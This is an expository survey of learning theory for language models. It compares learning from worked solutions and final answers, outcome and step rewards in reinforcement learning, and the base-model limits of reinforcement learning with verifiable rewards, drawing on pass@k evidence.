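For this class, the steps make a bigger difference to computation. With worked solutions, finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely. Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from final answers alone, under a hardness assumption that follows from standard ones in cryptography.

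### Guessing the hidden steps

An argument in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) also sets a general limit on how many examples the steps can save. The paper studies a rule that gives a probability for each next token, as a language model does, and the learner has to estimate the probability that the last token is a 1. The argument converts any method that learns from worked solutions into one that learns from final answers.

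Suppose the method needs ten worked solutions of 20 binary tokens each, but the steps for our ten prompts are hidden. The 200 missing bits have 2^200 possible values, or about 1.6 × 10^60. If we run the method once with each possible value, one run will use the true steps, and its predictor will be as good as if a teacher had supplied them.

Nobody can tell in advance which run that was, but fresh prompts with their final answers can separate good predictors from bad ones. As with the finite list of rules, the number of fresh examples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and the natural logarithm of 2^200 is only about 139. (The paper blends the predictors' forecasts instead of picking a winner, and repeats the procedure on three sets of prompts in case the original method fails on one.)

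If n worked solutions are enough for an error of ε/24, then (40T/ε)(1 + n) final answers are enough for an error of ε. With n = 10, T = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 88,000 final answers, though the number grows only in proportion to T. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that an overhead of order T/ε is unavoidable for some classes. Such an overhead can arise, for example, when a rule is defined by T secret bits and each worked solution shows all of them. One worked solution is then enough, but a learner that sees only final answers may have to determine each bit separately, using about 1/ε examples per bit.

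So at a fixed accuracy, hiding the steps multiplies the number of examples needed by at most a constant times T. For a larger vocabulary, the same counting argument also multiplies this bound by the number of bits in each token, which is about 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. When a task seems to need exponentially more examples without its steps, the cause must be something else. For parity it is computation, and for a learner that gets only one score per episode it can be exploration, which this argument does not cover.

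The limit also matters to anyone paying for data by the token, because a worked solution contains T tokens and a final answer only one, so the factor of T cancels. In the secret-string example with T = 1,000, the 50 worked solutions contain 50,000 tokens, while the final answers contain 3,900. Worked solutions are still good value if whoever supplies the answer has to work out the steps anyway, but much less so if a program can look the answer up.

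The comparison depends on the gap between ε and ε/24. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that if both learners must reach exactly the same error, the ratio between the numbers of examples they need can be arbitrarily large. Their construction has many faint biases, and a learner that ignores all of them has almost the maximum permitted error. Whether it stays within the limit then depends on one more fact, which the steps reveal but the final answers almost never do. The class has to be designed around the chosen ε, so the result matters more for the exact form of the theorem than for real tasks.

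The main drawback of the conversion is computation. It needs 2^200 training runs for ten short solutions, and no better method will avoid this problem for every class. The same paper studies a probabilistic version of linear thresholds, for which worked solutions again reduce the number of examples needed from roughly d² to roughly d. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class from worked solutions, but none can learn it from final answers if parity with noisy labels is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Gaussian elimination solves ordinary parity but fails when the labels are noisy, so changing the algorithm no longer easily makes up for the missing steps.

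### What one worked solution is worth

Worst-case bounds don't show how much the steps help on a particular task, and they can fail to show any benefit at all. For a finite list of rules, the standard guarantee is the same with and without steps, although the steps may well eliminate wrong rules faster. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure how much faster.

A rule is bad if it gives the wrong final answer on more than a fraction ε of prompts. For each bad rule, let p be the probability that it matches the true rule in both the steps and the answer on a random prompt. The *CoT information* is −ln p for the bad rule with the largest p, which is the hardest to tell apart from the true rule. For a finite class, the number of worked solutions needed is at most the sum of the logarithm of the number of rules and log(1/δ), divided by the CoT information.

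Suppose that, in a list of 1,000 rules, the bad rule that is hardest to rule out gives the wrong answer on 1% of prompts but takes different steps on half of them. Its answers match the true rule's 99% of the time, and −ln 0.99 is about 0.01. When the steps must match too, it agrees only half the time, and −ln 0.5 is about 0.69, so one worked solution is worth about 69 final answers. For 99% confidence, the formula gives 1,146 final answers or 17 worked solutions. The gain comes from prompts on which a wrong method happens to reach the right answer, which is common when the answer is just yes or no.

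Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on two small classes. One consisted of finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a string and then accept or reject it. The worked solution was the list of states visited. For strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that learning the machine's answers perfectly would take about 600 times fewer examples with the steps than without them, and in simulations it took between 100 and 1,000 times fewer. Longer strings made each worked solution more useful because it showed more of the machine's transitions. Showing only the first part of the list gave most of the benefit.

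The other class was linear thresholds with d = 8, T = 16 and every weight equal to −1, 0 or 1. The predicted saving was about sixfold and the measured saving about fivefold. These chains were longer than those of the automata, but the saving was about a hundred times smaller. The saving depends more on how sharply the steps distinguish a wrong rule from the right one than on how many steps there are.

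### When the steps add nothing, or do harm

If a worked solution comes from a rule the learner can represent, it is at least as useful as a final answer, since the learner can always ignore the steps. It is no more useful if the steps only repeat the answer, or if they are so unrelated to it that knowing how they are produced would not rule out any way of producing the answer. Doron-Arad and colleagues use prompts whose steps repeat the answer to prove that about d worked solutions are necessary for their threshold class, because a trace such as 1111 contains no more information than a single 1.

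Steps can also be irrelevant because the answer is too easy. The same paper describes a class in which the first token follows an arbitrarily complicated pattern but the last token, which is the answer, is always 0. No examples are needed to learn the answer, even though learning to reproduce the chain could take arbitrarily many.

Training on steps can do harm when the learner cannot reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues consider a class of rules in which one gives perfect answers but none matches the teacher's steps on any example. If training counts a solution as wrong whenever any part of it differs from the teacher's, all the rules get the same score, including the one with perfect answers. Training on the final answers would have found that rule. A small model that copies the steps of a much more capable one might have a milder version of this problem.

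Even correct steps that the learner can reproduce may be hard to use if they come from different people. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a mix of worked solutions that reach the same answers by different routes can be computationally hard to learn from, although solutions from any one source would be easy. An efficient algorithm exists if the learner can choose, as it goes along, which source to ask for more solutions. The number it needs from each source then does not depend on the target error.

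## One score per episode in reinforcement learning

In the theory of worked solutions, the learner received the correct answer to every training question. A reinforcement learner gets only one score for each episode, instead of a judgement of each of its H steps. In some settings it therefore needs about H times as many episodes as it would if each step were judged, and in others about 2^H times as many. The factor depends on how the steps combine into the score and on which situations the data cover.

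### Scores that add up

Suppose the 20-dial lock had a display that showed, after each pull, how many dials were right but not which ones. If we write each dial's position as +1 or −1, every pull gives a linear equation whose 20 unknowns are the right positions. Twenty random settings give 20 equations, which are independent about 99.9% of the time. The learner still gets only one number per pull, but it can find the right setting in about 20 pulls, compared with half a million on the silent lock.

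Jia and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for *offline* reinforcement learning, where the learner works from a fixed record of episodes that another policy (the data policy) produced. The record includes each episode's total score but not the step rewards that add up to it. Each step's reward depends only on the state and the action, and the learner has a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one.

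The method splits the record in half. On one half, it uses least squares to choose the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It uses that candidate to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, then passes the result to any existing algorithm that expects step rewards. If totals lie between 0 and 1, about H³ × C × log(number of candidates)/ε² episodes are enough for the fitted rewards to predict a policy's average score to within ε. The existing algorithm adds its own error to this. The number of extra episodes needed when step rewards are hidden is therefore polynomial in H, as long as C is small.

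### What the data have to cover

The factor C is needed because the fitted rewards must be accurate for policies other than the one that produced the data. There are two natural ways to measure how well the data cover a new policy.

*State-action coverage* compares the two policies' probabilities of reaching a given state and taking a given action at a given step. The coefficient C_sa is the largest ratio of the new policy's probability to the data policy's, over all steps, states and actions. *Trajectory coverage* compares the probabilities of complete episodes in the same way, and C_traj is the largest ratio. Small coefficients mean good coverage, and 1 is perfect.

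Suppose the record for the lock was made by setting each dial with a coin toss, and the state is which dial comes next. A policy that opens the lock always puts each dial in the right position, and a coin toss does so half the time, so C_sa is 2 however many dials there are. But only about one random setting in a million opens the lock, so C_traj is 2^20.

C_sa is never larger than C_traj, because the probability of passing through a state is the sum of the probabilities of all the episodes that pass through it. Earlier analyses of learning from total scores mostly used trajectory coverage, and their results suggested that outcome rewards were exponentially worse. The factor C in Jia and colleagues' bound is C_sa.

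### Why cancelling errors do no harm

It is surprising that C_sa is enough, because least squares fits only each episode's total reward. A fitted reward could be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another, and a new policy might take the overestimated step while avoiding the underestimated one.

Suppose an episode has two steps with two possible actions at each, and both first actions lead to the same middle state. The data include all four combinations of actions, and the fitted rewards add up to the correct total for each. If the fitted reward for one first action is 0.3 too high, the rewards for both second actions must be 0.3 too low, so the reward for the other first action must also be 0.3 too high. These errors cancel whichever actions a new policy takes.

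Jia and colleagues' *change of trajectory measure* lemma extends this to long episodes. It uses the *Markov property*, which is that what follows a state does not depend on how the episode got there. In the record, every way into a frequently visited state therefore occurs together with every way out. If the accumulated error differed much between the ways in, some of the totals would be wrong. The accumulated error at each such state must therefore be nearly the same for every way in, so a policy that moves among these states cannot build up a large error in its total.

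Rarely visited states may have larger errors, but the new policy reaches them at most C_sa times as often as the data policy did. The argument avoids exponential growth because it accounts for this state by state and never multiplies the ratios along an episode. The lemma shows that changing the policy multiplies the average squared error in the totals by at most about H³ × C_sa.

The simple fit-and-fill method needs good coverage of every policy the algorithm might choose. Otherwise the algorithm may choose a policy only because its fitted rewards are too high where data are scarce. A standard remedy is *pessimism*, which scores each policy by the least favourable rewards that still fit the data reasonably well. The data then only have to cover the best policy.

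### The price of a single total

A polynomial in H can still be large. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) let each step reward lie between 0 and 1, so that totals run up to H. Their pessimistic algorithm gets within ε of the best policy's score with about H⁴ × C_sa/ε² episodes, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. When the record includes step rewards, the corresponding minimum is H³/ε². Learning without step rewards therefore takes H times as many episodes, or 20 times as many for a 20-step task.

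The hard case is a chain with one state per step and two actions, which have average rewards of (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2. It poses no exploration problem, and the learner has nothing to learn about how states follow one another. The episode's label is either 0 or H, with the probabilities set so that its average equals the true total. Choosing the better action at one step raises the chance of the label H by only Δ/H, so an episode contains very little information about any single step.

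The single factor of H comes from comparing the worst-case task for totals with the worst-case task for step rewards, and these are different tasks. On the chain, visible step rewards would reduce the requirement to about H²/ε² episodes, because each episode would test every step separately, so the gap there is H². One of those two factors of H comes from the very noisy label. If the label were a sum of H independent noisy rewards, its random variation would be about √H instead of H, and about H³/ε² episodes would be enough.

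Ren and Xie's upper and lower bounds also match only up to logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The chain has 2^H candidates, so that logarithm is proportional to H. The right power of H for a given task is therefore less certain than the headline result suggests, but for sums with good coverage the amount of data needed is still polynomial in H.

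Both papers extend their results to preferences, where a person compares two episodes and picks the better one. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of each choice is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two totals. The learner fits step rewards to the choices instead of to the totals. Ren and Xie keep the same dependence on H apart from constants that describe the preference model, but these constants can be enormous. If totals range from 0 to 20 and a one-point advantage wins 73% of comparisons, the formula allows for about a billion times as many episodes. When two episodes differ by 20 points, the better one wins almost every time, so the choice gives almost no information about the size of the difference. Jia and colleagues regard this exponential dependence on the range of scores as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. This dependence matters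 little if the range stays fixed as episodes get longer.

### When every step has to succeed

The original lock has no display, and its score is the product of 20 step rewards, each 0 or 1. A goal such as never taking a forbidden action during an episode has the same form. Ren and Xie proved that with a score of this form, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H episodes, even when C_sa is only 2.

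Their proof starts with any two possible settings of the lock. A random episode hits one or the other with probability 2/2^20, so the chance of hitting either in 262,144 (2^18) episodes is at most one half. If no episode does, every score that could separate the two settings is zero, and the record is the same whichever is correct. The learner can then only guess, and for at least one of the two settings it will be wrong at least half the time. A wrong guess loses at least half the maximum score, because the learner's policy then gives some dial's right position a probability of no more than one half. The expected loss is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

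The expected loss after n episodes is at least ¼(1 − n × 2^(1−H)), so a loss below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) episodes. The number actually needed is higher, because the proof compares only two settings. For H = 20, the bound is 262,144 episodes, but after that many random episodes there is still a 78% chance that none has opened the lock, and a record without a success is almost useless. Reducing the expected loss to 1/8 would take about 2.2 million random episodes.

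The table compares three kinds of record for the same 20-dial lock, all made by setting the dials at random.

| What the record shows for each episode | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Whether each dial was right | 1 |
| How many dials were right | About 20 |
| Whether all the dials were right | More than 262,144 |

One episode is enough when the record shows separately whether each dial is in the right position. Each dial has only two positions, so a wrong dial must belong in the other one. Coverage is the same in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring.

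Ren and Xie measure the information lost in scoring with a coefficient, κ. It uses the ratio of how much two candidate sets of step rewards differ to how much the resulting scores differ over the data. For example, two candidates for the correct setting of a 20-dial lock might be opposite on every dial. If the score is the number of right dials, the ratio is exactly 1. If the score is 1 only when all the dials are right, the two candidates produce different scores on only two of about a million settings, and the ratio is over ten million.

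Taking logarithms to turn the product into a sum does not make the method for sums usable, because that method needs rewards within fixed limits. Almost every episode scores zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Other scoring rules can also hide what happened at each step. Ren and Xie describe a game-over rule under which nothing counts after the first step with a zero or negative reward. Under this rule, ten steps worth 0.1 each score 1 in total, and so does an episode with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 that fails at the third step. The total therefore doesn't distinguish steady progress from early failure, though step labels would.

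Learning from outcome rewards is hard only when successes are rare. When training a language model, starting from a good base model can make successes common.

### Text keeps the whole history

The result for sums depends on C_sa being much smaller than C_traj, but for ordinary text the two are equal. When a model writes one token at a time, the state is the whole text so far. The last state and the last token together make up the complete episode, so the state-action ratios at the last step are the ratios for complete episodes. The largest of these is C_traj, so C_sa is at least C_traj, and it can never be larger. Jia and colleagues point out this equality when they discuss direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

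The argument about cancelling errors is also no longer convincing. Each state includes its beginning, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The record therefore never shows one beginning combined with continuations that followed another.

Suppose the target is one particular answer of 100 tokens, and the model that produced the data gives each correct token a probability of 90%. C_sa is then about 38,000. It falls to 2.7 if the probability is 99% per token, and exceeds 10^45 if the answer has 1,000 tokens at 90% each. C_sa is smaller if many answers are acceptable, because the target policy can then be that model's policy restricted to its correct answers, which makes C_sa one divided by the model's success rate.

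Any right-or-wrong verdict can also be written as a sum of step rewards, if the state includes the whole history. Every step has a reward of zero except the last, whose reward is the verdict. The theorem for sums then applies to the silent lock, but C_sa rises from 2 to 2^20, so the guarantee is useless. The comparison with process supervision also becomes uninformative, because the step rewards are 19 zeros and the verdict, and lack the information an annotator supplies by marking each step of a proof.

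Jia and colleagues conclude from their theorem that any gap seen in practice between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than a shortage of information. The theorem alone does not support that conclusion for token-by-token text. It fits robotics better, where the positions and speeds of the joints can summarise everything in the past that matters. Text would fit better if each step depended only on the question and the latest step, as in the format Abbe and colleagues used for long graph paths.

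### Making step labels out of outcomes

Text has a practical advantage over a fixed record because a model can restart from any point in a solution. Several research groups use this to turn outcome rewards into step labels. They let the model continue many times from a given step and count how often the final answer is right. Jia and colleagues asked which number calculated from these continuations should serve as the step reward.

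One candidate is the *Q-value*, the expected final score after taking the step if a fixed policy then finishes the episode. Another is the *advantage*, the Q-value minus the expected final score before the step, which measures how much the step helped or hurt.

Jia and colleagues proved that maximising the total advantage over an episode is the same as maximising the original outcome, whichever policy finishes the episodes. The advantages that a new policy collects over an episode add up, on average, to its expected score minus the finishing policy's, and the finishing policy's expected score is a constant. They also proved that maximising the total Q-value can fail, with an example in which the resulting policy falls short of the best possible score by at least a third.

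Suppose a problem has two routes to a solution, A and B. The finishing model chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. On route A, it always takes a wrong next step and fails, although a different next step would always lead to a solution.

| Plan | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, then the right next step | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 100% |
| Route B | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 60% |

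The sum of Q-values is higher for route B because it counts the same 60% chance at both steps. The sum of advantages is higher for route A, at 0.4, which equals the improvement over the finishing model.

This theorem describes accurately measured labels, but measuring them accurately can be hard. On the silent lock, when coin tosses set the remaining dials, the advantage of a correct first dial is positive but far too small to detect in a reasonable number of continuations. Labels estimated from continuations are useful when the model that finishes the attempts already succeeds fairly often.

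### Learners that choose their own episodes

A learner that chooses its own episodes can explore what it has not yet seen, so it is not limited to the coverage of a fixed record. The relevant limit is then *coverability*, C_cov, the best coverage coefficient that any single set of data could achieve for all the candidate policies at once. Coverability depends on the environment and the policies, but not on the rewards.

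Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that about C_cov × d × H³/ε² episodes are enough when the score is a sum scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where d is roughly the number of parameters in the candidate functions. This is within a factor of about H of the guarantee for a comparable algorithm that receives step rewards.

The algorithm is optimistic. In each round, it chooses the step rewards and predicted future scores that give the highest predicted total while still fitting the episodes so far, and it adopts the policy that follows from them. For each step h, it then runs one episode that follows this policy up to step h and switches to a fixed reference policy afterwards, which helps separate the effects of early and late choices. If the predicted total was too high, the scores from these episodes will reveal the error.

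The learner has to consider the step rewards and the predicted future scores together. Fitting the step rewards first and then planning with them is simpler and works on a fixed record with good coverage, but it can get stuck here. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps and two candidate reward functions. In the true function, the first step is worth 0.20 whatever the learner does, and the second is worth 0.20 for action 1 and 0.19 for action 2. In the false function, the first step is worth nothing, and the second is worth 0.38 for action 1 and 0.39 for action 2.

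Both candidates predict a total of 0.39 for action 2, but the false one predicts only 0.38 for action 1. A learner that settles on the false candidate will keep choosing action 2 and will never get a score that rules that candidate out. It stays 0.01 below the best score however long it runs. An optimistic learner tries action 1 because one candidate that fits all the scores so far predicts 0.40 for it. It gets 0.40 and drops the false candidate.

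The positive result has little direct use for unrestricted text. With A possible tokens at each of H steps, there are A^H texts, and for each text, some policy concentrates on it. No dataset can give every text a substantial share, so C_cov is A^H.

### Two steps that cancel

Besides coverability, a simple structure in the step rewards can make a task learnable, because it lets the learner generalise from a few actions to all the others. Chen and colleagues proved that a total score can destroy this structure completely, even when the score is just the sum of the step rewards in a two-step episode.

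In their construction, the environment has a secret direction v in d-dimensional space. The learner chooses a direction a from a large set that includes v, and no two directions in the set are very close to each other. Let ⟨a, v⟩ stand for the similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and smaller otherwise. The average step rewards are:

- Step 1: ⅓ × (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + a bonus)
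- Step 2: ⅓ × (1 − ⟨a, v⟩)

The bonus is ⅓ if a is exactly v and zero otherwise. It comes from a function that stays flat until the similarity passes a threshold, then rises linearly.

A learner that sees the step rewards can use the second reward as a noisy measurement of how close its guess was. The measurement is linear in v, so the learner can estimate v by combining measurements from guesses in different directions. About d²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best score.

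The two similarity terms cancel in the total, so the average score is 7/9 for the right direction and ⅔ for every wrong one, no matter how close it is to the right one. This is the same problem as the silent lock, with one setting for each direction in the set. The set can contain about 1.5^(d/2) directions (about 25,000 for d = 50 and 640 million for d = 100), so any learner that sees only totals needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

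This is consistent with the positive result. Each first action leads to its own state, so C_cov is as large as the number of directions, and the guarantee based on coverability is exponential too. Step rewards make the task easy only because they are linear, a property their total lacks. A guarantee that relies on the structure of the step rewards may therefore no longer hold when the learner sees only their sum.

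The exponential gap requires almost perfect cancellation. If a tenth of the similarity term remained in the total, the learner could still follow it, although it would need roughly 100 times as many episodes as with the full term. Such near-complete cancellation is more likely in a proof than in an ordinary task.

### The computing cost of exploration

These results count episodes and leave out computing time. The general algorithm of Chen and colleagues must solve a difficult optimisation problem over all the candidate functions in every round. They found a simpler version for deterministic environments, but it still has to search a whole class of functions.

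Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, proved that exploration can take much more computation than prediction. They study environments with rich observations, such as images, where each observation comes from one of a few hidden states. Prediction here means ordinary supervised learning, in which the learner estimates the average label for an observation. Exploration means finding a set of policies that together reach all the hidden states. For any constant k, they construct a family of environments in which exploration takes at least n^k times as long as prediction, where n is the problem size. The proof assumes that parities with very noisy labels are hard to learn.

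Both tasks need only polynomially many examples or episodes, so the gap between them is computational. It doesn't depend on whether rewards are given for outcomes or for steps, since the exploration task has no rewards. Golowich and colleagues show a related result for learners that do have rewards. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can find a good policy in every environment of this kind, even if calls to a perfect prediction routine don't count towards its running time.

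## Fine-tuning a pretrained model on right and wrong answers

A pretrained language model already gets many steps right, so its tasks are rarely pure cases of the silent lock. Developers have the model write many solutions, check the final answers with a program, and train it to produce more solutions like the correct ones. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

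### Learning from successes

The simplest method is a *policy gradient*. The model writes a solution y to a problem x, and the training program changes the model's weights by

learning rate × reward × ∇ log p(y | x).

The last factor is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make the same solution more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training makes a correct solution more likely as a whole, including any pointless steps, while a wrong solution leaves the weights unchanged.

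In many practical methods, the model also learns from failures. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice in the experiments below, samples several solutions to the same problem and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. This makes wrong solutions less likely, but only if another solution in the group was right, because every score is zero when all the solutions fail.

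Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and every step must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 194 attempts. Only about 4% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, but that is enough for training to start, and training speeds up as the model improves. At 95% per step, one attempt in 13 succeeds. At 50% per step, about one attempt in 10^15 succeeds, so at a million attempts a second the first success would take about 36 years.

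When successes are rare, each attempt also provides very little information. A right-or-wrong verdict provides one bit if both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. For a success rate of p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. At a success rate of 0.5%, that is about 0.05 bits, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong". If there is only one correct solution and the model gives it a probability of 0.5%, a worked solution provides 7.6 bits, as much as about 170 attempts.

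### A cost of about 1/α

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows how the amount of training needed depends on the base model. In its setting, a response has N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities, and every prompt has exactly one correct response. The model represents each possible next token as a fixed list of features, and training changes only how those features are weighted, which is like training just the last layer of a network.

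They also make a *margin assumption*, which is that some setting of the weights scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other, provided all the earlier tokens are correct. Because the weights and features are limited in size, γ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones.

Let α be the probability that the base model gives to the correct response. The researchers proved that a variant of policy gradient can raise this probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² checks of final answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because of the margin γ, the model needs only about 1/γ² corrections. Each correction requires a correct response to learn from, and finding one takes about 1/α samples from the base model. The 1/ε term accounts for the prompts that the model already answers correctly but must go through to find its remaining mistakes.

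With γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 29,000 checks if the base model succeeds once in 194 attempts, and about 10^17 if it succeeds once in 10^15. In the worst case, no other method with the same access to the base model and the final verdicts needs far fewer checks.

### The likelihood quantile and the base-model barrier

Some prompts are harder than others, so α varies between them. The *likelihood quantile* at ε is the value of α that separates the hardest fraction ε of prompts from the rest. To bring the average error below ε, the model has to learn all but about a fraction ε of the prompts, so the likelihood quantile replaces α in the formula's 1/α term.

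Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least 10% on nine-tenths of the prompts, and does no better than random typing on the rest. Outcome rewards can then bring the error down to 20% with about ten samples per correction. Reaching 5% requires correct responses on some of the remaining prompts, and random typing takes about k^N attempts to produce one. Because of this *base-model barrier*, outcome rewards can quickly improve what the base model sometimes gets right, but going further can take a number of samples exponential in the length of the response.

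Better pretraining does not remove the barrier in general. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, any pretraining on fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) correct examples leaves the likelihood quantile at the level of random typing. With many more examples than that, ordinary supervised training already has an error of about ε. In this worst case, outcome rewards are therefore impractical with too few examples and unnecessary with many more. Real base models are seldom this extreme, since they solve many problems once in ten or once in a hundred attempts. Outcome rewards help most on those problems.

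The researchers illustrated the barrier in a simulation with 128 tokens per response, 32 choices per token and prompts in 32 clusters. After pretraining, the model gave the correct response a probability below 10^-12 at the centres of four clusters. Training with outcome rewards for about four million attempts left these four probabilities near zero, while training with rewards for each token raised their average.

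They also compared Qwen3-8B, a model further trained for reasoning, with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The trained model did better overall, but both failed completely on the hardest problems. This is weak evidence for a barrier because each problem was attempted only 64 times. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 64 about 94% of the time.

### Checking every token

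The barrier disappears if the learner can check each token as it goes. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's version, a checker reports whether the response so far matches the correct one. If the latest token is wrong, the learner keeps the tokens before it and redraws that one. The number of checks per correction is about N divided by the lowest probability the base model gives any correct token, and never much more than N × k. In their simulation, N × k is 4,096, whereas k^N is more than 10^192.

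For the 50-step solution with 50% accuracy per step, this takes about 100 checks instead of 10^15 attempts. At 90% per step, it takes about 56 checks instead of 194 attempts. If people have to do the checking, those 56 checks could easily cost more than the 194 attempts.

The result assumes that the checker is never wrong and that there is only one correct response. A real proof can usually continue in several valid ways, and a valid step may not help complete it, so "correct so far" is harder to define. Outcome rewards also work better when several solutions are acceptable. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate checker and how to handle noisy responses.

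### Few verdicts, many samples

Foster and colleagues consider an easier task than the silent lock. The difference in reward between two responses is a linear function of d features, so a verdict on one response also provides information about others. An existing algorithm needs only about d²/ε² verdicts here, however poor the base model is, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

Foster and colleagues proved that efficient computation still requires a good base model. In their proof, only one response among a huge number is good. The learner can sample from the base model until it finds that response, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient. It can also search for model weights that make the response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with d. The theorem applies to any learner that has to sample responses from the model, unless it requests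 nearly as many verdicts as there are possible responses.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few verdicts and, up to polynomial factors, as few samples as the theorem allows. It first draws many responses from the base model and requests verdicts only on those whose features differ enough from the ones already judged. The number of verdicts in this phase stays bounded no matter how many responses it draws. Slow or expensive verdicts therefore need not be the bottleneck, although a poor base model will be.

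### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

The theory suggests that RLVR mostly makes the base model's occasional successes reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

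The table shows one of their training runs, in which a 7-billion-parameter model practised on 2,000 mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
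| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Success on the first attempt more than quadrupled on the practice problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell slightly. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses do not explain the base model's results. The researchers read its solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics questions it had answered correctly and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

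Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Such a limit was almost inevitable in the run above. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts at each, so over 450 steps the model made about 230 attempts at each practice problem. A problem that the base model fails 256 times in a row would probably have produced no success in training either, unless progress on other problems carried over.

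A model trained on a much stronger model's worked solutions did better than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. This also fits the theory, because a worked solution can contain a method that the learner would almost never have found by itself.

### Re-examining the evidence from repeated attempts

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public RLVR models on 1,000 problems and found that much of the evidence for the crossover was statistically weak. In all four of the models that Yue and colleagues had also used, the base model appeared to overtake the trained one, but the crossover was statistically significant in only one, and narrowly, before correcting for the number of tests. The other three crossovers may still be real, since Yang calculates that some comparisons need several thousand problems to detect such small losses.

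The limit on response length also affected the results. Base models tend to write longer solutions, and a solution that exceeds the limit counts as wrong. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's solutions and 12% of its trained version's. The base model never overtook the trained version at that limit, but it did at 32,000 tokens.

Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. The table gives the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

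| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason, 7 billion parameters | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion parameters | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two smaller models have statistically significant losses, but the two larger ones do not. ProRL's developers trained it for unusually long on varied tasks and argued that this extends what a model can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), their evidence includes letter puzzles on which the base model did poorly. A model can gain new abilities on such puzzles and still lose some on competition mathematics, where its base model was already strong.

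The average losses were small, but success rates on some individual problems rose or fell sharply. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. In both smaller models, about 3% of the problems went from occasional success to none, usually because the model had come to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Without these problems, the trained models would have stayed ahead. Most of the other hard problems became easier, so a problem's initial difficulty did not alone determine whether RLVR helped.

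Yang also trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. Four versions learned from outcome rewards on 8,000 practice problems, and a fifth learned from worked solutions to 1,405 of the same problems. First-attempt accuracy rose by 23 percentage points for one of the outcome-trained versions and by 12 for the version trained on worked solutions. With 4,096 attempts, the four outcome-trained versions solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the version trained on worked solutions solved 24 more. Only the increase of 24 is statistically significant, and it agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for training on a stronger model's solutions.

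Other results from 2026 are also mixed:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points on the first attempt, while its success rate within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.
- In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not.
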